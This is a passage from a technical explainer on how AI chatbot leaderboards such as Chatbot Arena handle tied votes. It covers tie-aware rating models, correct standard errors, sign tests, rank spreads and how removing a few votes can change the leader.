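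These results support Tang and colleagues' view that similar ratings explain ties poorly. The two papers recommend different treatments of ties, but their tests also differ. Tang and colleagues tested whether pulling ratings together after a tie improves predictions, while Ameli and colleagues tested whether a more flexible model predicts ties better. A tie can be predictable and still carry little information about which model is stronger.

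The treatments can lead to the same scores. In the earlier example of models X and Y, a Davidson model with a separate tie parameter for each model gave the same leads as discarding ties. Neither paper directly tests whether ties still improve the predicted win rates after allowing for each pair's tendency to tie. If they did, the papers would conflict, because discarding ties would lose useful evidence.

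### Ties between related models

Bakshi and colleagues found that related models tie more often than unrelated ones. In 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, ties made up 44% of battles between versions of the same model, 43% of battles between different sizes from one generation, such as Llama 3 8B and 70B, and 35% of battles between unrelated models. Related models tend to have similar scores, but they also tied more often in most comparisons with unrelated pairs that had similar score gaps.

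Similar wording may partly explain the ties, since pairs of models whose answers shared more words tied more often, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.43. But the ties didn't mean the models were equally good. When voters picked a winner between related models, they chose the stronger one more often than Bradley–Terry predicts. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive battles against the 8B version, while the two models' results against other opponents implied 60.3%.

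This affects the choice of tie rule. When ties were discarded, the log-odds between versions of one model were 1.37 times what their scores implied. When ties were counted as half-wins, the factor was 1.19, because the many ties moved the results closer to even.

Bakshi and colleagues then added six parameters to a tie-aware model so that tie rates and win odds could depend on how two models are related. The added parameters lowered the log loss on a held-out random fifth of the votes by about 0.001, from about 1.05. Nearly all of this improvement came from the tie parameters. No model's rating changed by more than 8 Elo points.

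### Ties that depend on the prompt

Neither Ameli and colleagues' model nor this correction uses the prompt. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read a prompt and predict every chatbot's score on it. One version also predicts a Rao–Kupper tie parameter for the prompt, so it can predict that two chatbots will tie often on one prompt and rarely on another.

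Another version treats "both are bad" as an outcome of its own. It imagines a bad model with a fixed score of zero. If the two chatbots' scores on a prompt are a and b, then

P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b)

P(first wins) = e^a / (e^a + λe^b + 1)

The second chatbot's chance of winning has the same form with a and b exchanged, and the remaining probability is that of an ordinary tie. The parameter λ also depends on the prompt, and higher values make ties more likely. With λ = 2, two chatbots that both score 0 have a 33% chance of "both are bad" and a 17% chance of an ordinary tie. If both score 2, the chances are 6% and 30%. The two chatbots are as good as each other on both prompts, but they usually give acceptable answers only on the second.

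Frick and colleagues tested their method on 41,507 held-out battles. Prompt-specific leaderboards predicted the outcomes much better than a single average leaderboard did. The improvement was several times the average leaderboard's improvement over assigning every outcome the same probability. The test doesn't show how much prompt-specific ties contributed, because the chatbots' scores also changed with the prompt.

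*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) gives more direct evidence that prompts affect tie rates. It compares pairs of models on programming problems, and in one analysis counts a tie whenever both models' programs pass the benchmark's tests. Gemini won only about 13–14% of comparisons with the much smaller Gemma-3-4B on the original prompts, and most comparisons were ties. After the researchers rewrote the prompts to suit particular users, Gemini's win rate rose to 23–41%. The models were the same, so the change in prompts must have caused the difference. However, a person might still have preferred one of two programs that both passed the tests.

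*DualEval* (2026) estimates how difficult each prompt is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Many of its prompts were too easy or too hard to separate the models it tested. It uses a reward model instead of people's votes to compare arena answers, so its results show where ties are likely but not how often people would declare them.

### Repeating the test

A leaderboard operator can test the tie rules by fitting scores to some of the battles and predicting the rest. Bakshi and colleagues held out votes in three ways. Holding out random votes tests predictions for familiar pairs, holding out all votes for some pairs tests whether scores carry over to new match-ups, and holding out the latest votes tests whether scores stay accurate as models and voters change. If the leaderboard updates its ratings after each vote, the operator needs to tune K separately for each rule.

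Log losses are comparable only if they cover the same outcomes. In Ameli and colleagues' results, Bradley–Terry had a log loss of 0.635 without ties and 0.655 with half-wins, while Rao–Kupper's was 1.010. The higher loss doesn't mean Rao–Kupper is worse, because it also had to predict ties. A fair comparison uses each rule's scores in the same tie-aware formula, such as Davidson's, to predict wins, losses and ties.

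The scores also need rescaling before the comparison. If the true gap is 1 but half-wins shrink the estimate to 0.5, the log loss on decisive battles rises from 0.582 to 0.609, even though both gaps put the same model ahead. The operator can fit a scaling factor and a tie parameter for each rule on a separate set of battles, then compare log losses on the held-out battles. Reporting the loss on decisive battles separately is useful because a rule can predict ties better without improving the predicted win rates. To measure uncertainty, the operator can resample whole pairs of models, as Bakshi and colleagues did, because votes on the same pair share the same errors.

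The next step is to plot the tie rate against the rating difference. The ratings should come from decisive battles only, because counting ties as half-wins pulls together the ratings of models that often tie. Ties would then seem linked to closeness in ability even if they weren't. "Tie" and "both are bad" need separate curves. Adding the Davidson and Rao–Kupper predictions to the plot shows whether the range of ratings is wide enough to distinguish those predictions from a flat line.

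If judges favour the answer they see first, the plot should account for the order of the answers. In a version of Davidson's model that Arnaudo and colleagues describe, ties are then most common when the first answer is worse by just enough to cancel the bias. Frick and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's voters had little bias towards either side, but model judges often favour one side.

For prompt difficulty, the operator can have several models label the prompts without seeing the votes, and ask people to check a sample. Plotting difficulty and closeness separately could be misleading if strong models receive harder prompts, so a table that combines them is safer. These tie rates are invented:

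| Prompts | Models within 50 points | Models over 200 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 42% |
| Hard | 25% | 14% |

Here, ties depend on both difficulty and closeness. A tie-aware model whose tie parameter depends on difficulty could use the difference between the columns without treating every tie on an easy prompt as strong evidence that the language models are equal. If only the rows differed, ties would carry no information about the gap between the language models, and the operator could discard them. The operator would still need to weight the win rates by difficulty, because discarding ties removes more of the easy prompts.

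## Judging how far to trust a small lead

Under any tie rule, a lead of a few points may be due to chance in which votes were collected. The standard error measures how much the estimate varies by chance. If the votes are independent, the true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time. Ties make it easy to calculate a standard error that is too large or too small.

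### Standard errors for one record

A model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses against one opponent scores 0.60 if each tie counts as half a win. The correct standard error for that score is 0.044, but software that uses other methods will report 0.049 or 0.035.

Each battle gives the model 1, ½ or 0 points. The variance is the average of the squared points minus the square of the average:

(50 × 1 + 20 × ¼) / 100 − 0.60² = 0.55 − 0.36 = 0.19

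Dividing by 100 battles and taking the square root gives 0.044.

The familiar binomial formula, s(1 − s) for a score of s, assumes that every result is 1 or 0. Here it gives a variance of 0.24 and a standard error of 0.049. Squaring a 1 or a 0 changes nothing, but squaring ½ gives ¼, so each tie adds ¼ less to the sum of squares than the binomial formula assumes. If t is the share of ties, the correct variance is

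s(1 − s) − t/4

which is 0.24 − 0.05, or 0.19. The t/4 is the variance that coin flips would add. An operator who breaks each tie at random should use the binomial formula, because the coin flips really do make the score less certain.

The third figure comes from duplicating every battle so that half-wins can be entered as whole numbers. If software treats the 120 wins and 80 losses as 200 independent results, it gives a standard error of √(0.24/200), or 0.035, which is 21% too small. Without ties it would be 29% too small, but the binomial formula overestimates the standard error when there are ties, which offsets part of the shortfall.

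The size of both errors depends on the tie rate. For evenly matched models with 35% ties, the binomial standard error is 24% too large, and the standard error computed from duplicated rows is 12% too small.

The next table converts the same record to Elo points, with one row for each treatment:

| Treatment of the 20 ties | Lead | Standard error | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
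| Half-wins, correct variance | 70 | 32 | 2.23 |
| Half-wins, binomial formula | 70 | 35 | 1.99 |
| Half-wins, duplicated rows | 70 | 25 | 2.81 |
| Discarded | 89 | 40 | 2.21 |
| Davidson model | 89 | 40 | 2.21 |
| Rao–Kupper model | 74 | 33 | 2.23 |

The correct treatments give different leads, but each lead is about 2.2 standard errors from zero.

### Repairing the duplicated rows

The bootstrap is one way to fix this. The operator draws 100 battles at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, refits the scores, and does this many times. The spread of the refitted scores gives the standard error. The operator has to draw the battles before duplicating them, so that the two halves of a tie stay together. Drawing 200 rows from the duplicated file would reproduce the false standard error of 0.035.

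According to Clayton, Arena's older code drew 100 such samples and used their median as the score and their quantiles as the error bars. While speeding up this code, Clayton first merged identical battles into single rows with counts and then resampled those rows. The results were very different, because drawing or missing one merged row added or removed every battle in it. The solution was to draw the counts from a multinomial distribution, which gives the number of times each kind of battle would appear in an ordinary resample.

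The other repair is a robust variance, or sandwich variance, which uses the fit's actual errors instead of the errors that Bradley–Terry predicts. For the record above, the squared errors add up to 19, while the model predicts 24. The standard error of the gap is √19 / 24, or 0.18 in log-odds, which is the 32 Elo points in the first row.

With this method too, the software needs to add the errors on a battle's two rows before squaring them. If it squares the error on each duplicated row separately, the answer is 25 points again.

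Chiang and colleagues tried both bootstrap and sandwich intervals and chose the sandwich intervals because they were narrower in large samples. In simulations with known scores, the intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. The ranking package LMArena released also calculates its intervals from a formula instead of a bootstrap.

### A test of "no difference"

To test whether two models differ, an analyst assumes that wins and losses are equally likely and calculates how surprising the record would be. Counting each tie as half a win gives a score 0.10 above the expected 0.50. Under the assumption, a win or loss is 0.5 from the average and a tie is exactly on it, so the variance per comparison is a quarter of the share that aren't ties, or 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. Over 100 comparisons, the standard error is √(0.20/100) ≈ 0.0447, so z is 0.10 / 0.0447 ≈ 2.24.

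Discarding the ties leaves 50 wins in 80 battles, a win rate of 0.625. Its standard error under the same assumption is √(0.25/80), or 0.0559, and z is 0.125 / 0.0559, which is also 2.24. The two calculations agree for any record because both reduce to

z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

This is the sign test, which excludes ties. A value of at least 2.24 in either direction would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. Using the binomial formula with half-wins would understate the evidence (z = 2.00), and duplicating rows would overstate it (z = 2.83).

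Ties do affect the size of the lead. Suppose another model has 50 wins, 920 ties and 30 losses. Its z is also 2.24, so the evidence that it is better than its opponent is equally strong. But its half-win score is 51%, a lead of 7 Elo points instead of 70. Somebody who switched to this model would notice a difference in only 8% of battles. For this record, the binomial formula overstates the standard error of the score by a factor of 3.5.

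Ties also raise the number of battles needed. Suppose a model leads by 10 Elo points among decisive battles, which means it wins 51.4% of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual 5% level, the operator needs about 9,500 decisive battles, or about 14,600 battles in all if 35% of them tie. Choosing pairs carefully reduces the number only slightly. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, adaptive sampling needed 16,400 votes to reach a given precision in the scores, compared with 17,200 for random sampling.

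Arena reports that adding votes from direct chats narrows its confidence intervals. Part of the benefit per vote comes from leaving out skips, since 65 decisive votes give as much information about which model is preferred as 100 votes that include 35 ties.

### Tied battles and tied ranks

A tied battle is one visitor's verdict on two answers, while a tied rank means that the votes don't show which model is ahead. Either can occur without the other. Two models that have each won 30 of their 60 battles against each other share a rank, although no battle was tied. A model with 500 wins, 9,200 ties and 300 losses against its opponent has a z of 7.1, so it is clearly ahead even though 92% of the battles were ties.

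Arena's leaderboard now gives each model two kinds of rank. The raw rank is its position by score, and no two models share one. The rank spread is the range of ranks the model could hold given all the confidence intervals. Arena defines its two ends for a model M as follows:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower limit is above M's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of models whose upper limit is above M's lower limit

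The second count has to exclude M itself, because M's upper limit is always above its own lower limit. M's best rank is the one it would have if its score were at the top of its interval and every other model's score were at the bottom of its own. Its worst rank comes from the reverse case.

Sample output from the ranking package of LMArena provides an example. The table treats four of its models as a complete leaderboard:

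| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March preview) | 1098 | 1082 to 1114 | 1 | 1–2 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073 to 1086 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Grok 3 preview | 1071 | 1064 to 1079 | 3 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061 | 1055 to 1067 | 4 | 3–4 |

No model's lower limit is above o3's upper limit of 1086, so o3's best rank is 1. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, have upper limits above o3's lower limit of 1073, so its worst rank is 3.

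Arena treats two models as tied when their rank spreads overlap, which is a loose standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 count as tied because either could be second, even though Gemini's entire score interval lies above Grok's. Gemini is second only if o3 passes it, and Grok is second only if it passes o3. Grok isn't ahead of Gemini in either case.

The LMArena (2026) blog index dates the post on this ranking method to 14 November 2025. The earlier leaderboard used only the best-rank formula, so the four models above would have ranked 1, 1, 2 and 3. A new model with few votes has a wide interval, which could put it in joint first place, and the earlier leaderboard did not show how low its true rank might be.

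Rank spreads are also less certain than the 95% intervals behind them, because a spread depends on every model's interval and each interval has its own 5% chance of missing the true score. Chiang and colleagues described wider intervals that contain every model's true score at once with 95% probability. They showed both versions in their paper because a strict guarantee about ranks requires the wider intervals, but those are more conservative. LMArena's sample output uses the ordinary intervals for one model at a time, which extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

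### The same leaderboard under two tie rules

Arena's figures from 2026 include one leaderboard calculated both with ties and without them. These are its top four models:

| Raw rank | Developer | Score with ties | Spread | Score without ties | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 1–3 | 1550 ± 13 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 1–3 | 1547 ± 7 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 1–8 | 1533 ± 8 | 1–7 |
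| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 3–10 | 1526 ± 8 | 3–11 |

Leaving out ties removed about a quarter of each model's votes. The first model's lead over the fourth grew from 19 points to 24, and the intervals widened by roughly a third. Because the leads and intervals grew together, the rank spreads hardly changed, much as the sign test would suggest. The leads were smaller with ties included, as would be expected if each tie counted as half a win for both models.

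The first eight models kept their order. An Anthropic model that had been outside the top ten replaced a Google model in ninth place. The Google model's rank spread with ties was already 4–20, so a change of one place there means little.

### Why overlapping intervals don't prove equality

With ties included, the first and third models have overlapping intervals, 1516 to 1536 and 1505 to 1517. Overlap is the wrong test of whether the votes can separate them, because it allows for one model being at the bottom of its interval while the other is at the top of its own, and both errors are unlikely to be that large at once.

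If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(10² + 6²), or about 12. The lead is 15 ± 12, an interval that excludes zero. When two models have equally wide intervals, a lead becomes significant at about 71% of the lead needed for the intervals to stop overlapping.

Scores from one fit aren't fully independent, so the operator should calculate the interval for the difference from that fit. Shared opponents can make two scores rise and fall together, which makes the difference more certain than it would be if the scores were independent. Battles between the two models push their scores in opposite directions and make the difference less certain. If two models have only met each other and their scores add up to zero, the margin of error for the difference is the sum of their two margins, so checking whether their intervals overlap gives the right answer.

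An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that two models are equal. The first model leads the second by 4 ± 11 points, so it could be anywhere from 7 points behind to 15 points ahead. This is good evidence against a 30-point difference, but not against a 10-point one.

### How few votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top place. Checking every possible set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. The refit confirms every change they report, but the search can miss votes that matter only in combination, so failing to find a set that changes the ranking doesn't prove that the ranking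 is stable.

They counted ties as half-wins. The second column below uses the models' scores. The third uses the older interval-based ranks, which let several models share first place, and gives the number of votes that changed which models ranked first.

| Votes | Removed to change the top score | Removed to change who holds first place by intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 of 57,477 | 29 |
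| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 75 |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 160 |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 25 |
| MT-Bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 92 |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much lower-ranked models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Without them, GPT-4-0125-preview moves from second to first, past GPT-4-1106-preview. One visitor had asked how to make pip-installable Python classes, and the other had asked for C++ projects for a student's CV. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which favoured GPT-4's answer each time.

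None of the votes removed in the Chatbot Arena tests was a tie. This is because a vote's influence in Bradley–Terry depends on how far the result is from the expected score. If a model should beat its opponent 95% of the time, a loss misses the expected score by 0.95, a tie by 0.45 and a win by 0.05. Between equal models, a tie matches the expected score exactly. A search for the fewest votes to remove will therefore select upsets before ties. Ties still matter to the ranking, because changing the tie rule changes the value of every tie at once.

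Any narrow lead can disappear when a small share of the votes is removed, as the one on Chatbot Arena did after the removal of two votes out of 57,477. Suppose a model has 5,100 wins and 4,900 losses against a rival, which gives z = 2. Removing 201 of the wins, or 2% of the votes, puts it behind. With a million decisive votes, removing 0.2% erases a lead with the same z. The required share shrinks as votes accumulate, even though the statistical evidence is equally strong. The two-vote result is mainly evidence that the top two models' scores on Chatbot Arena were almost equal.

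Other results from the paper fit this explanation. When Huang and colleagues removed every battle involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of 2. Removing the second to fifth models raised the number to 63. Lower down the original leaderboard, changing which model ranked tenth took one vote, as did changing which ranked twentieth.

Removing votes at random has a much smaller effect. Huang and colleagues ran 100 trials, each dropping a random 1% of votes, and Chatbot Arena's leader stayed first in 77 of them. On the other eight datasets, which included basketball and tennis results, the leader never changed.

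The interval-based results are harder to dismiss, since intervals are supposed to keep readers from trusting such a small lead. On Chatbot Arena, removing 29 votes brought another model into first place. But interval-based ranks can also change abruptly. If two intervals almost touch, a few votes can make them overlap and change the rank, even though the evidence has barely changed. The ends of a rank spread have the same weakness.

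MT-Bench was the most stable of the language-model datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges may be the reason. But it also had only six models, with GPT-4 ahead of Claude-v1, so a wider gap at the top could explain much of the difference in stability. Among other things, they advise arenas to ask voters how confident they are and to filter out prompts that don't separate models.

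### Errors outside the interval

Confidence intervals usually treat votes as independent, but one visitor to an arena may cast many votes and favour the same style each time. Resampling visitors instead of individual votes would account for this, if the operator keeps an anonymous label for each visitor.

The order of the battles is another source of error on leaderboards that still use Elo. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that shuffling the battles changes the scores enough to make models of similar ability hard to compare. Operators often reduce this error by averaging scores over many shuffles, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model instead avoids it.

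New models need extra caution. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, an article about the research by Daynauth and colleagues, reports that Bradley–Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and that it could make a newer model look too strong. In Arena's figures above, the leader had 4,273 votes and the sixth-placed model had 84,375. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if it tested the model anonymously before release and the model has not yet collected enough new votes.

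### What to report with a small lead

- Wins, ties and losses as separate counts for each pair of models, with "both are bad" in its own column. From these a reader can calculate the sign test and the correct standard error, neither of which can be recovered from a score of 60% alone.
- The result with ties as half-wins and with ties discarded. If the order of two models depends on the rule, the standard errors show whether that matters. For models X and Y in the earlier example of a reversal, the difference was less than half a standard error under both rules.
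- An interval for the difference between the models, calculated from whole battles. The model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses leads its opponent by 70 points with half-wins, with an interval from 9 to 132. Without ties it leads by 89, with an interval from 10 to 167.
- The smallest lead worth acting on, chosen before looking at the results. With half-wins, a 20-point lead means about 6 more wins than losses per 100 battles. If that is the threshold, an interval entirely above 20 justifies switching models, and one entirely between −20 and 20 justifies treating them as equal. An interval from 9 to 132 does neither, so the operator needs more battles. Price can set the threshold: in Arena's figures with ties, a Google model 29 points behind the leader costs 62% less, and the scores predict that it would lose about 8 more battles than it won in every 100 against the leader.
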